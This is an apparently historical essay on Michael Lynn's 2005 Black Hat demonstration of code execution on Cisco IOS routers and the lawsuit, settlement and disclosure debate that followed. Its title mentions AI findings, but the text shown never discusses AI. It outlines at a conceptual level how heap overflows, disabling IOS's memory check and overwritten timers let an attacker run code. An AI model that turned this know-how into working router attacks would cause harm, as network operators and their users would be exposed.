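# Michael Lynn's 2005 Black Hat talk on Cisco routers, and what it shows about disclosing dangerous AI findings

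## What Lynn found in Cisco's router software, January to June 2005

Michael Lynn, a security researcher, showed that an attacker could take control of routers made by Cisco Systems, the leading manufacturer. He presented the work on 27 July 2005 at Black Hat, a computer security conference in Las Vegas. Cisco and Lynn's employer, the Atlanta company Internet Security Systems (ISS), had tried to stop the talk. Lynn resigned to give it, and the two companies sued him and the conference the same day. The research had started six months earlier, when ISS asked Lynn to look into a different flaw in Cisco's software.

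### Routers, ISS and the disclosure debate

A router is a specialized computer that passes packets, the small units in which data crosses the internet, from one link to the next until they arrive. Zetter (2005), in *Cisco Security Hole a Whopper*, reported for Wired that Cisco made the majority of the routers on the internet's backbone and in many company networks. *ISS Caught in the Middle in Cisco Security Flap*, a post on Princeton CITP's technology policy blog, made the looser claim that Cisco routers handled "nearly all" internet traffic. These routers ran IOS, Cisco's Internetwork Operating System, which is unrelated to Apple's phone software.

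An attacker who crashes a router cuts off the network behind it. According to Zetter's report of Lynn's talk, an attacker who controls the router can read the email passing through it, block it, or change its words without the sender or recipient noticing. Routers are also harder to repair than ordinary computers. A flaw in Windows leaves the network running, so the fix can still travel over it, but Lynn asked how anyone would ship anything once the routers were dead.

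ISS sold vulnerability scanning and protection products, and its research team, X-Force, looked for flaws in other companies' software. ISS therefore had a commercial reason to understand the flaws in Cisco's software, and Lynn described the two companies as competitors. Jeff Moss ran Black Hat, where researchers presented such findings each year. In *Implications of the Lynn Cisco Research, and Moving Forward*, Moss (2005) described Black Hat's mission as providing current and "vendor neutral" security information.

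In 2005 security professionals disagreed about how much of that information to publish, and when. Advocates of full disclosure wanted the details of flaws published. *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher* (Schneier, 2005) argued that customers cannot choose sensibly between products whose flaws they do not know about, and that a vendor that can suppress news of a flaw has little reason to fix it. But publication also helps attackers. Many people, including Bruce Schneier, therefore backed "responsible disclosure", now called coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the vendor first and gives it time to respond before publishing. Schneier accepted those guidelines but objected to companies enforcing them with lawyers. He argued that vendors had to plan for surprises because some researchers would never follow the guidelines.

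Cisco counted itself among the supporters of coordinated disclosure. In a statement on the day of the talk, it cited an "industry established disclosure process" (quoted in a reply to ferg, 2005, on a network operators' mailing list). Giving a vendor a head start makes sense if the vendor will explain the flaw once the fix is out. Cisco shipped the fix in April but didn't publish its explanation until the end of July.

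### How an overflow works, and why IOS seemed safe

A program that receives data from a network stores it in a buffer, an area of memory with a fixed size. If the program doesn't check the length of the data, a sender can supply more than the buffer holds, and the excess overwrites the memory next to it. Usually the program then reads nonsense from the overwritten memory and the device crashes, which security specialists call denial of service.

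The neighboring memory may also hold values that determine what the program does, such as the location of the next instruction. If an attacker can control precisely what spills over, and knows how the memory is laid out, the device keeps running and carries out the attacker's instructions, which is called code execution. The small program that the attacker gets the device to run is called shellcode, because it often opens a shell, or command prompt. The same programming mistake can cause a crash or code execution, depending on how much the attacker knows and controls.

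The second result looked out of reach on IOS. *Cisco IOS Router Exploitation* (Lindner, 2009) later explained why. IOS is in effect one large program whose parts all share the same memory, with nothing to stop one part from overwriting another's data. A part that misbehaves may already have damaged any other, so the only safe response is to restart the whole router. If an attacker guesses wrong, the router restarts, and the operators of important networks watch for restarts around the clock. IOS also checks part of its own memory every 30 seconds and restarts if it finds damage. There are also many versions of IOS. Lindner got 272,722 results when he searched Cisco's catalog for versions that could do basic routing. The versions arrange memory differently, so an attack built for one may just crash another.

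This turns most attempts to exploit the underlying mistakes into crashes but does not remove the mistakes, and an operator who has only seen crashes may conclude that nothing worse can happen. The abstract for the talk Black Hat had scheduled, *Cisco Ios Security Architecture* (Lynn, 2005), described IOS as "perceived as impervious" to code execution from overflows. Lynn thought this belief had left the software weaker. According to Tech Monitor (2005), he told his audience that people had not done this kind of research because "it wasn't supposed to be possible", which left many bugs to be found.

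### What FX had already done

The belief was out of date well before 2005. Lindner, a German researcher better known as FX, of the group Phenoelit, had been attacking IOS in public for three years. Richard Bejtlich's blog post, TaoSecurity's *Mike Lynn Settles*, describes FX's 2003 Black Hat talk on overflows in IOS, which extended a 2002 talk. It also mentions an article in the hacker magazine Phrack and a working exploit for an older IOS release. The agenda in FX (2003), *more embedded systems*, lists "Phenoelit's usual" new Cisco vulnerability and exploit. In an interview that Vulners carries in a rough machine translation, FX dated his first successful attack to the end of 2001 and said he was sure that others had succeeded before him.

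Michael Dillon thought earlier work had left Lynn very little to add. In *Cisco crapaganda*, Dillon (2005) objected to the phrase "Lynn's exploit techniques" because someone else had published them in more detail and with source code. Moss was hardly neutral, since Cisco and ISS had sued his conference along with Lynn, but he held that nobody before Lynn had proved that an attacker could *reliably* get a remote command prompt on an IOS router through an overflow. Smith, introducing a follow-up study in *Cisco IOS Exploitation Techniques* almost two years later, also credited Lynn with the first reliable demonstration.

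FX is probably the best judge of Lynn's contribution, because he knew the subject and had no reason to give away credit. In *ISS vs. Cisco*, FX (2005) wrote that Lynn had built on Phenoelit's work but that Lynn's shellcode was "entirely different". In the interview, he called Lynn's method more ingenious and more stable than his own, since it depended less on guessing locations in memory. It also gave the attacker a live connection to the router, whereas FX's early attack had replaced the router's configuration file.

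FX wrote his post after ISS's chief technology officer, Chris Rouland, emailed him in August 2005 to ask for his IOS shellcode. FX replied that it had been on his website since 2002. He added that Phenoelit would keep reporting flaws to Cisco and would publish advisories only after Cisco had tested and released fixes. FX had shown that IOS was open to attack and had stayed on good terms with Cisco's security staff.

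### From the January advisory to the Atlanta demonstration

Most of what follows comes from *Router Flaw Is a Ticking Bomb* (Zetter, 2005), an interview Lynn gave to Wired days after the lawsuit ended. Neither ISS nor Cisco has given a comparably detailed account of the conversations it describes. Some of the dates and facts can be checked against other documents, but Lynn is the only source for the quoted remarks and the scenes inside ISS.

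On 26 January 2005 Cisco published the advisory *Multiple Crafted IPv6 Packets Cause Reload*. IPv6 is the newer version of the protocol that addresses and carries internet traffic, and many routers did not use it in 2005. Cisco warned that an attacker could force a router to restart by sending it specially made IPv6 packets, and could keep it out of service by continuing to send them, but did not mention code execution.

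ISS wanted to protect its customers against the flaw and asked Cisco for details. Cisco refused, according to Lynn, so his managers asked him to find the flaw by reverse engineering IOS, which meant turning its machine code back into something a person can read. Lynn's lawyer, Granick, who calls herself "clearly partisan", wrote in *An Insider's View of 'Ciscogate'* (2005) that Lynn worked from the software Cisco sold and never had its source code. James Baldwin, who spoke to Lynn in Las Vegas and whose posts TaoSecurity quotes, gave the same account, but his information also came from Lynn.

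Lynn worked through the night and found something worse than Cisco had described. ISS called Cisco to say that this might be a different bug, but it would let an attacker run code. By Lynn's account, Cisco accused ISS of lying and answered, "It is impossible to execute shell code on Cisco IOS." Lynn's managers were annoyed, so they made IOS his new research project and told him to prove Cisco wrong.

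He had indeed found a different flaw. Cisco tracked the two under separate bug numbers, and its advisories describe them differently:

| | Flaw announced on 26 January | Flaw that Lynn used |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker sends | Several crafted IPv6 packets | A crafted IPv6 packet |
| From where | Remotely | The router's local network segment only |
| Effect, according to Cisco | Restart, or a lasting outage if repeated | Restart, and potentially code execution |
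| Fix | Announced with the advisory | Released in April without an advisory |

Lynn also told Wired that Cisco had discovered the second flaw about two weeks before he did. If so, Cisco already knew of the bug when it told ISS that code execution was impossible, and presumably thought the bug could only crash a router.

ISS and Cisco did begin to work together. Lynn said Cisco took no part in the reverse engineering, but helped to find and confirm vulnerabilities and did not try to stop him. It is a little unclear when the cooperation began. Zetter reported from the conference that ISS was already assessing Cisco's products with Cisco when the bug turned up, but Lynn said in the interview that the cooperation came later, after an unfriendly start.

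Cisco still doubted the result, so ISS invited it to a demonstration. On 14 June two Cisco employees came to the ISS office in Atlanta: Mike Caudill, whom Lynn called a customer advocate, and an engineer who introduced himself as an IOS architect. Lynn ran the attack for them and recalled that the engineer's "jaw hit the ground". Lynn thought Cisco probably saw the slides for the Black Hat talk that day too.

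By then the talk was being planned. Lynn said the idea came from ISS, which submitted the talk and asked him to give it, and Moss supports his account. Two months before the event, around the end of May, Lynn signed over the rights in the material to Black Hat on ISS's behalf. The presentation also passed ISS's internal marketing review three times. Lynn said Cisco took the plan seriously only when it saw the talk listed on the conference website.

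Around the end of June, Lynn quarreled with ISS over the exploit. He said managers told him to give the full working version to all the company's sales engineers and to its penetration testers, whom clients pay to attack their systems. Lynn objected that it would leak. One colleague answered, "That's Cisco's problem." Another said this could be Cisco's "Witty worm", a reference to a self-spreading program that had attacked ISS's own products in 2004 and infected more than 12,000 machines in about an hour. Lynn refused and resigned on the spot. ISS persuaded him to stay by giving him control over who could see the exploit.

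Nobody else has confirmed Lynn's account of this scene, which flatters him. But it fits his later decision to withhold the working attack from his audience in Las Vegas. He wanted people to know that the attack was possible, but told Wired that even after the talk he did not want them to see the exploit.

### The flaw, the technique and "no new vulnerability"

Lynn found a specific bug in how IOS handled IPv6 and a general way to use an overflow in IOS to take control of the router. In much of the later argument, people confused the two.

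This particular flaw could be exploited only under fairly narrow conditions. In its advisory of 29 July, two days after the talk, Cisco (2005) wrote that an attacker had to send the packet from the network segment directly attached to the router. Only devices configured for IPv6 were vulnerable, though some large models turned it on automatically when operators enabled another common feature. Customers could install a fixed version or turn IPv6 off. The same day, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University issued vulnerability note VU#930892, *Cisco IOS vulnerable to DoS or arbitrary code execution* (CERT/CC, 2005), which listed the same limits and repeated the warning that an attacker might crash the device or take it over. The note adds little independent evidence, because most of its information came from Cisco.

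Cisco had also fixed the bug months before, and its spokesman John Noh told InformationWeek that the patches went out in April. In April and May, Cisco withdrew many old versions of IOS from its website. According to TaoSecurity, this might have been a reaction to Lynn's findings or planned long before. Customers who had upgraded were safe from this bug, but Cisco had given nobody a reason to hurry, and Lynn said that operators rarely updated a router unless something was making it crash.

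The technique had no such limits. John Kinsella, a member of the network operators' list, thought it misleading to call the affair an IPv6 problem. He pointed out in *Holy Grail* (2005) that the IPv6 bug was only Lynn's example, and that patching it did nothing about the next overflow. The security company Symantec, which had been unable to test Lynn's claims, warned in InformationWeek's report that flaws once rated "low risk" might now be exploitable. SANS Internet Storm Center's *More Cisco/Blackhat* (2005) similarly advised companies with Cisco equipment to patch, because bugs that had looked like mere crashes might let an attacker run code. Its handlers saw nothing fundamentally new in the talk, but they did see "a new quality of exploitation".

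This explains two statements from Cisco that seem to contradict each other. On 27 July, in a release quoted by Schneier, the company said that Lynn's talk was "not a disclosure of a new vulnerability" and only explored ways to expand how known ones could be exploited. Two days later, it wrote in its advisory that the vulnerability "was disclosed on July 27, 2005 at the Black Hat security conference". Alfred Huger of Symantec confirmed that the bug in the advisory and the bug in the talk were "one and the same".

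Both statements can be true, because Cisco had found and patched the bug without disclosing it. Customers received the patch in April with no explanation of what it repaired. Moss, who did not side with Cisco in the dispute, agreed that Lynn had revealed no new vulnerability. But most readers of Cisco's release would have taken "known" to mean that the flaw was publicly documented, which it was not.

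Noh defended the silence by citing Cisco's rules. InformationWeek reported that Cisco issues an advisory when a fix is available, when someone is actively exploiting the flaw, or when there is a "heightened sense of public awareness". Noh said the talk had met the last condition. But under the rule as reported, the April patches had already met the first, so either InformationWeek misreported the rule or Cisco did not follow it.

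Neel Mehta, a colleague of Lynn's on ISS's X-Force team, said in eWeek's *Cisco Tries to Quash Vulnerability Talk at Black Hat* (2005) that the exploit was technically an "architecture issue" rather than a vulnerability, and that ISS would not necessarily brief its customers on it. That was a reasonable description of the technique, but it also meant that the more far-reaching half of Lynn's work fell outside the usual process of patches and advisories, so Cisco and ISS customers had no assurance of hearing about it.

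## The talk, the lawsuit and the settlement, July 2005

Lynn would have told those customers in his talk, which ISS had wanted him to give for months, but Cisco wanted more time. Mehta told eWeek that the two companies agreed to cancel the talk or scale it back so that Cisco could make IOS "immune" to the attack. Lynn said the wait would be a year. Cisco was then testing a new design of IOS, and Moss wrote that both Lynn and FX thought this design would make a router worm possible for the first time. According to The Register's *Settlement reached in Cisco flaw dispute*, Lynn told reporters that waiting until a worm was possible would not serve the nation's interests.

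### ISS withdraws the talk

ISS canceled the talk on Monday 25 July, two days before Lynn was due to speak. Its spokeswoman, Angela Frechette, said in SC Magazine's *Cisco researcher quits to expose critical IOS flaws* that the work "needed more research before going public". A Cisco spokesperson told eWeek that the companies had already agreed in early July that Lynn should not give the talk, and had learned only the week before the conference that an early draft was in the printed proceedings. Both dates could be right, since The Register reported three weeks of negotiations between Cisco, ISS and Black Hat. Moss remembered getting "conflicting signals" from ISS as the show approached.

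By then Black Hat had printed the book. Shortly before the conference opened, workers cut Lynn's material out of it, and the organizers held back the CDs containing his slides. Cisco acknowledged to eWeek that it had removed the material, but accounts differ on who did the cutting. The Register reported that Black Hat let Cisco employees do it. Granick (2005) wrote on her blog that Cisco had sent temporary workers, but she had heard this secondhand, since she did not reach Las Vegas until Wednesday afternoon. Frechette said that ISS had asked Black Hat to remove the pages. The Register reported that 10 pages were removed, and eWeek reported 20, possibly because ten sheets printed on both sides make 20 pages.

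Cisco and ISS offered a joint talk in place of Lynn's. Cisco's *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005), issued on 28 July, describes a presentation that would discuss the flaw but leave out Cisco code and anything else that might help an attacker. Black Hat declined the offer. As Granick understood it, the organizers had given the slot to Lynn, who was free to change his subject, and they saw no reason to give it to Cisco just because the talk concerned a Cisco product. She never saw the joint talk and believed Lynn had not either. If it was as Cisco described, the companies were ready to discuss the flaw in public that week, and the remaining dispute was over how much detail to give and who would give it.

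Lynn's substitute topic was the security of voice over IP (VoIP), the technology that carries telephone calls over the internet. Granick wrote that ISS made him choose another subject, and Moss called the VoIP talk his "back-up speech". But Rouland said there "was never a VoIP presentation" and that ISS had meant to cancel the session, according to a news report preserved in Hettinga's mailing-list post *All your routers are belong to us* (2005). The organizers evidently believed there was a VoIP talk, because they announced it to the audience.

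### The talk on 27 July

Rouland and SC Magazine both said that Lynn resigned from ISS on the Wednesday morning, and the magazine reported that he did so about an hour before he spoke. The audience had just heard that the router talk was off because of "circumstances beyond our control". Lynn told them that he had quit his job and would discuss routers after all, although he expected a lawsuit.

Lynn had misled ISS and the organizers in order to give the talk. eWeek's *Researcher Defends Decision to Spill Beans on IOS Flaw* (2005) reports that at a press conference the next day, he admitted telling both that he would comply with the request not to discuss the flaw. He and Moss blamed the last-minute removal of his slides on poor communication by the companies. A Cisco spokesman rejected that, suggested that others had deliberately withheld information from Cisco, and cited Lynn's admission.

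On stage, Lynn demonstrated an attack that gave him a command prompt on a Cisco router. He said he had first disabled "check heap", IOS's regular memory check, and then used an older trick to make the router run his code. Darryl Taylor, a security researcher in the audience, said that Lynn "got a shell really easy" after many people had said it could not be done. Rouland stressed that Lynn's router was directly connected to the attacking machine and that the demonstration did not show an attack across the internet.

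Lynn put short pieces of IOS machine code on his slides to show how he had found the flaw, but he did not release the exploit. A system administrator who attended told SC Magazine that Lynn was "leaving out certain critical information". Lynn told Granick that the Cisco employees who had vetted the material could not build an exploit from it, and she wrote that other researchers thought doing so would take a lot of work. Cisco complained that the code and "code pointers" could *aid* an attacker, which the talk could well have done without giving anyone a working exploit.

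Lynn justified the talk by saying that hackers had already stolen the IOS source code, the readable version that programmers write, and that nobody steals it "to not hack routers". He would not elaborate. Cisco said it knew only of a May 2004 leak of parts of the code. Granick reported that Lynn also thought Chinese hackers were working on router attacks, based on "some web searching". The evidence he made public of an imminent threat was therefore thin. He also told the audience that anyone who kept up with patches would probably be fine. Schneier noted that Lynn ended the talk by pointing to his résumé and asking for a job.

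### The four claims

That afternoon Cisco and ISS sued Lynn and Black Hat in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They asked for a temporary restraining order to stop the defendants from spreading the material further. A judge can issue such an order quickly, before hearing a case in full. Granick, who ran Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, was at the conference to give her own talk and had introduced herself to Lynn a few hours earlier. She read the court papers in her hotel room and decided to represent him.

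Cisco said in its statement that it acted because Lynn and Black Hat had ignored "established industry practices and procedures for responsible disclosure", not because Lynn had found a flaw, and that it had gone to court only as a last resort. The offer of a joint talk supports that explanation. But the disclosure practices were customs that a court could not enforce, so the companies had to sue over property and contracts.

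| Claim | Company | Allegation | Lynn's defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the slides | ISS | Lynn made the presentation as an employee, so ISS owned it | The bullet points had little originality, the use was fair, or Lynn shared the copyright |
| Copyright in the code | Cisco | Lynn's slides reproduced code from IOS | He used small, edited excerpts to explain the flaw, which is fair use |
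| Trade secrets | Cisco | Lynn revealed secrets that someone had obtained by taking IOS apart | Cisco sold the software openly, and the law permits reverse engineering |
| Confidentiality agreement | ISS | Lynn broke his promise to keep ISS information secret | ISS identified no secret of its own that he had revealed |

In American copyright law, fair use allows limited copying for purposes such as commentary and research. Granick thought it so obviously covered the code excerpts that the claim was hardly interesting to argue.

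Moss answered both of ISS's claims by saying that Lynn had signed over rights to Black Hat on ISS's behalf in May, and that ISS had cleared the presentation. Moss was a defendant, so he had an interest in this argument. It weakens the copyright claim, at least for the version that ISS submitted, and ISS could hardly call the material secret after sending it to a conference for printing. But ISS withdrew its permission in July, and the argument does not settle what Lynn owed ISS after that.

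The confidentiality claim was probably the strongest of the four. Lynn had done the research as an ISS employee and presented it against ISS's instructions. Granick accepted that Lynn might hold information he had promised ISS to keep secret, but she replied that he had disclosed no ISS information beyond what was in the presentation. Her reply leaves open whether the presentation itself broke the promise.

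### Was reverse engineering a misuse of trade secrets?

Cisco's trade secret claim interested the lawyers most, because it could have affected every researcher who takes commercial software apart. California law, as Granick quoted it, protects information that has economic value because it is not generally known, if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The owner must also show that someone obtained it by "improper means". Under the California Civil Code's *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (2005), these include theft, bribery and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, but not reverse engineering "alone".

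Cisco relied on its software license to get around that exception. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, set out the complaint's argument in Freedom to Tinker's *Cisco Claims Its Product is a Trade Secret* (2005). Cisco regarded the machine code in its routers as a trade secret, and its customers, including ISS, had promised not to disassemble it. Someone the companies did not name had disassembled it anyway, and Lynn had published the results knowing how that person got them.

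Felten objected first that Cisco sold the supposed secret, its machine code, to almost anyone who wanted it. Throughout the complaint, the companies called it "source code", which Cisco did keep secret, but Lynn had only the machine code. A Cisco vice president made the same error twice in a short sworn declaration. Granick doubted that a product flaw could be a trade secret at all. By that logic, she wrote, a carmaker could claim as a trade secret the fact that its car blows up when hit from behind.

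The claim was also awkward for ISS, which was one of the plaintiffs. A Cisco spokesperson told eWeek that Lynn had violated his end-user agreement, but Felten found no allegation in the complaint that Lynn had accepted one, only that ISS had. So if taking IOS apart was wrongful, ISS was the likely wrongdoer. Moss made the same point, adding that Cisco had never brought such a claim against ISS.

The remaining question was whether breaking a license can turn lawful reverse engineering into improper means. Granick argued that ISS had promised not to reverse engineer the software, which is different from promising to keep something secret, so breaking that promise might be a breach of contract but would not be a misuse of trade secrets. She had some support from Justice Moreno of the California Supreme Court, who had written in 2003 that no one had recognized a company's power to redefine improper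 means through a consumer form contract. But he wrote this in a separate opinion, which did not bind other courts.

Later judges have disagreed about it. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel LLC et al*, a 2012 federal case, Judge Ronald Lew dismissed a trade secret claim against a company that had downloaded a trial version of a program, reverse engineered it in breach of the license and built a competing product. The company had obtained the program honestly, and Lew held that the license did not change that. He added that a duty of secrecy usually comes from employment or a position of trust, and that California courts had not found that a form license creates one.

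The California Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *SoCal Diesel v. Extrasensory Software* (2021). A maker of truck-engine accessories had paid a programmer $5,000 to work out a rival's unlocking algorithm, knowing that the license forbade it. The court reasoned that a person who enters a contract intending to break it commits fraud, and that the word "alone" in the statute means reverse engineering is improper when accompanied by another wrong. It also noted that software can remain a trade secret after sale if using the product does not reveal it, which partly answers Felten's first objection. The court did not officially publish the opinion, so lawyers in California generally may not cite it as precedent.

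Lynn would probably have won on this claim under either approach. The license made no difference under Lew's reasoning. The appeal court's reasoning would have required Cisco to show deliberate fraud, and ISS, not Lynn, had accepted the license.

### The settlement of 28 July

Granick wanted to fight the case but explored a deal first because she owed that to her client. She and Andrew Valentine, who represented both companies, had outlined a settlement by 1:30 on Thursday morning. The deal nearly failed a few hours later, when she marked up his draft heavily just as he was leaving for court. The lawyers then told Judge Jeffrey White that they might be able to settle, and worked on the text by phone until 2:30 in the afternoon. White entered the agreed order the same day. eWeek reported that the companies had also obtained a temporary restraining order, but in Granick's account the settlement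 talks replaced the hearing.

The result was a stipulated injunction, a court order whose terms the parties write themselves. Lynn and Black Hat agreed never to distribute the presentation, the video or the decompiled code. Lynn also accepted several duties of his own:

- He had to return his Cisco material and stop using the decompiled code for any purpose. He could not distribute any of his other work from ISS either.
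- He had to name the people and websites he had given the material to. Kletnieks (2005), in *Boing Boing*, a post to the network operators' list, quoted a clause that gave him until 5 p.m. that day to have any postings of his own taken down.
- He had to give a third party a copy of his research data for forensic analysis, and then erase the data from his machines.

The lawyers spent over an hour discussing how the companies could check that Lynn had kept none of the material, without searching his private files or other people's. Black Hat had to hand its video of the talk to Cisco, and the companies later had its copies of the material forensically wiped.

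Lynn could still discuss internet security using lawfully obtained material and continue studying Cisco products. Messmer (2005), in *Cisco, ISS, Michael Lynn and Black Hat sign legal accord*, quoted the order as forbidding him from "unlawfully" reverse engineering Cisco code, which is narrower than the complete ban eWeek reported. The order therefore added little to what the law already required of him, and it did not settle whether reverse engineering that broke a license would be unlawful.

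The court did not ask Cisco to prove anything before issuing the injunction. Granick said she had agreed to it because it ended the case. But reports made the order sound like a victory on the merits. Business Recorder wrote that the companies had "won" a permanent court order and called it a ruling. Lee Bromberg, an intellectual property lawyer, told Messmer that Cisco "must have had some basis" for showing the court that Lynn was obliged not to reverse engineer.

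Cisco also overstated what the order established. Its statement said the order referred to "the fact" that the companies had prepared an alternative talk and that Black Hat had refused it. According to Granick, Cisco and ISS had insisted on stipulating this "between themselves". The judge had made no finding about it, and Lynn and Black Hat had not agreed to it.

The settlement is easier to understand from the burden of a court fight than from the strength of either side's case. "Cisco has a gazillion dollars and he is an unemployed guy," Granick told The Register. Even a winning defense would have taken money and time that Lynn did not have. He had already given the talk, and the settlement mostly required things he was willing to do anyway. *CIS ED Helps Whistleblower Settle Dispute with Cisco* (2005), from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, quotes him as saying that without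 Granick he would be in "really serious trouble". The settlement also gave the companies quick control of the material that Lynn and Black Hat still held, and let them avoid a hearing at which ISS might have had to explain its own part in the reverse engineering.

Because the parties settled, White did not rule on any of the four claims, and the case set no precedent. His order bound the parties to their agreement, but other researchers still did not know whether a software license could stop them from doing similar work.

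Cisco and ISS had promised to dismiss the suit in return for compliance. The deal almost failed on Friday morning, when Cisco's general counsel told Granick that the presentation was still on Black Hat's web server and that she should prepare for a possible contempt hearing. Black Hat persuaded the companies that this was a mistake. According to Moss, who had spent more than three months dealing with lawyers, the companies had dismissed the case against Black Hat by 9 November, and Lynn's civil case was also over.

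### The FBI inquiry

A few hours after the lawyers filed the settlement, two FBI agents began asking questions on the conference floor. They told Granick that they had come from the Las Vegas office at the request of the office in Atlanta, where ISS was based, and that they did not want to speak to Lynn yet. She assumed that Valentine's clients had known about a criminal investigation when they settled, and left him a furious voicemail. Cisco's general counsel and ISS's outside lawyer both said they had not known, and she later apologized to Valentine.

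Felten wrote for Princeton CITP that the suspected crime was apparently the disclosure of ISS's trade secrets. The civil settlement could not protect Lynn from prosecution. Granick also pointed out that some courts had treated breaking a software license or an employment contract as unauthorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, so breaking a contract could be a crime.

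Rumors spread that night that agents had arrested Lynn or raided his home. Granick phoned FBI offices until an agent called back at 12:30 a.m. and said there was no arrest warrant. On 5 August she wrote that prosecutors had not brought charges, that she was confident they never would, and that she expected the investigation to end soon. Lynn had by then hired a lawyer in Atlanta to handle it. It is unclear how or when the investigation formally ended. Moss did not mention it in November when he reported the end of the civil case.

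## Whether the disclosure did good or harm, August 2005 to 2026

The injunction bound only Lynn and Black Hat, so other people kept publishing the slides. Within days, more than half a dozen sites had copies, according to LinuxSecurity (2005). On 3 August, Schneier (2005) linked to more than a dozen in *More Lynn/Cisco Information* and reported that ISS's lawyers were sending letters to make sites remove them. A news item quoted on the network operators' list NANOG, in *speaking of lynn* (2005), attributed such letters to Cisco's lawyers, and both companies may have sent some. The editors of a networking site took down their photographs of the slides after ISS began legal action, but noted in SmallNetBuilder's *Owning IOS at Black Hat 2005* (2005) that readers might still find full copies online.

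The copies in circulation differed from the slides Lynn had shown at Black Hat. Schneier noticed that they carried the ISS logo, which Lynn's slides did not, and that Lynn had blacked out the critical pieces of code for the talk. An attacker could therefore probably have learned more from the leaked copies than from the talk.

The lawsuit also gave hackers a motive to reproduce the attack. That weekend, at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, half a dozen researchers sat in a room with two Cisco routers and tried to do so. They saw this as the logical answer to Cisco's attempt at censorship, according to a second item from LinuxSecurity (2005). One predicted, "It won't take us six months". If they succeeded, they did not announce it. When the security firm IRM published its own study of the attack in 2007, "very little" was still known about the attack, according to the summary in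 SecuriTeam's *Cisco IOS Exploitation Techniques Paper* (2007).

Lynn soon found work at Juniper Networks, Cisco's chief rival. A Juniper spokesman had confirmed by early November that the company employed him, according to eWeek's *Cisco IOS Hacker Finds Work at Juniper* (2005).

### The fix of November 2005

Cisco's July advisory covered the IPv6 flaw but not the technique Lynn had presented. Seltzer (2005), in *Where Does Truth Lie in Lynn/Cisco Case?*, complained that the company's advisories "don't really talk about the shell code problem". Cisco published an advisory that addressed the problem on 2 November.

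The weakness was in IOS's timers, which make the router run code at a set time. IOS kept them in the heap, the pool of memory that its running tasks share. An attacker who overflowed a buffer there could change a timer so that IOS ran the attacker's code when it went off. Cisco added checks that the timers were intact (Cisco 2005). All products running IOS needed the change, and customers could get it only by upgrading.

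Naraine (2005), in *Cisco Patches Black Hat IOS Flaw*, called this a "comprehensive fix". Cisco wrote only that the checks "should reduce the possibility" of an overflow leading to code execution. The Register's *Cisco protects routers against 'Black Hat' bug* (2005) explained that an attacker still needed some other flaw to cause the overflow, and the checks removed none of those flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2005-3481* (2005) reproduces the issue's entry in the CVE catalog, which assigns a number to each publicly known vulnerability. The catalog's editors described the issue as a general weakness and wondered whether to reject the entry. Naraine also reported that Lynn's exploit code was publicly available. Cisco had written only that the code existed and that Lynn had used it on stage, and it knew of no malicious use.

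The timer checks are the clearest benefit traceable to Lynn's work, because Cisco attributed them to research that followed his demonstration. But Cisco had already asked for time to strengthen IOS, so it might have added the checks without a public talk. The publicity may have made Cisco work faster, since it had wanted a year but protected the existing versions in just over three months.

### The case for Lynn

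Lynn's main defense was that Cisco's customers had a patch but didn't know why they needed it. Operators rarely touched a working router, and he wanted to change that habit. "The time to talk about this is before the critical problem comes around," he told Zetter. He expected that problem to arrive with the version of IOS that Cisco was testing. On existing routers, he said, an attacker had to break into one machine at a time, but an exploit for the new version could "take everything". He said the new design was a better architecture but would be less secure, presumably because an attack that worked on one router would work on many others.

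Coursey (2005) argued in *Cisco Is Shooting Itself in the Foot* that attackers already knew about the problems, or that people should assume they did, which left only Cisco's customers "out of the loop". FX's publications support the claim that attackers knew, at least for those who followed the subject. Some customers agreed that they had been left out. According to a news report quoted by Schneier, Joseph Klein, a security analyst at a Honeywell subsidiary, was furious that Cisco had not disclosed the flaw and helped arrange a meeting between Lynn and government technology staff.

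Lynn said other officials were grateful too. By his account, government investigators took him aside after the talk, joked about having a van ready, and then thanked him. He also said US-CERT, the federal computer emergency team, had invited him to Washington to help with national strategy. Nobody else has confirmed these stories, and he told them while the FBI was investigating him.

Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, said in eWeek's *Cisco Suit Settled but Debate Rages* (2005) that the disclosure rules could favor vendors too much, since vendors decide for themselves when to deal with a flaw, while criminals reverse engineer software regardless of the law. In the same article, Stephen Toulouse of Microsoft defended coordinated disclosure. By that standard, Lynn had waited long enough to discuss the IPv6 flaw, which Cisco had already patched, but not long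 enough to discuss the technique.

### The case against Lynn

Ward (2005), in *Thanks, Mike Lynn*, argued that Lynn had shown hackers a target they "did not have" before. He cited a Washington Post blog in which an anonymous DEF CON attendee described an international group working around the clock on an exploit. Ward was wrong that the target was new, since FX had been publishing attacks on IOS since 2002. He also thought the research had taken Lynn years, when it had taken about six months. But far more people were looking at IOS after the talk than before it, and some of them, like the DEF CON group, meant to build the attack.

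Schneier blamed the companies for that. He wrote that if they had let Lynn speak, the talk would have been "just another obscure presentation" at the conference. He was probably right about how little attention it would have received. But Lynn shares some of the blame, because he went on stage expecting a lawsuit.

*Black Hat researcher Lynn no hero to global security* (Winkler, 2005) made the fullest case against the talk. Winkler argued that Lynn was no whistleblower, because Cisco had already patched the flaw and competent administrators had probably installed the fix. He therefore thought that news of the talk reached mostly people who had patched and people who wanted to attack, and would never reach the operators who most needed the warning. He compared the case to Blaster, a Windows worm that, by his account, appeared within a month of a much-publicized disclosure and did billions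 of dollars of damage.

His claim about administrators is hard to accept, because Cisco had not told them what the April patch repaired. The comparison with Blaster is also weaker than it looks, because an attacker could send Lynn's packet only from the router's own network segment and had to tailor the attack to each router's version of IOS. Bill Woodcock, who studied internet routing at the nonprofit Packet Clearing House, said in eWeek's *Ciscos Black Hat Actions Spark Mixed Reactions* (2005) that the variety of IOS versions made the chance of exploitation "very low". His assessment makes the talk look less dangerous but also less urgent, and he would have preferred to give Cisco more time for testing.

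Winkler's other complaint was that Lynn had broken agreements he had knowingly made. He argued that only a complete cover-up could excuse that, and Lynn admitted there hadn't been one. Seltzer agreed that Lynn's next employer could not trust him with confidential material, though Juniper evidently hired him anyway. Even Schneier, replying to a reader, conceded that Lynn "might very well have initially acted irresponsibly". But he thought Lynn was right to speak once Cisco tried to silence him, because free speech mattered more than a flaw in a Cisco product.

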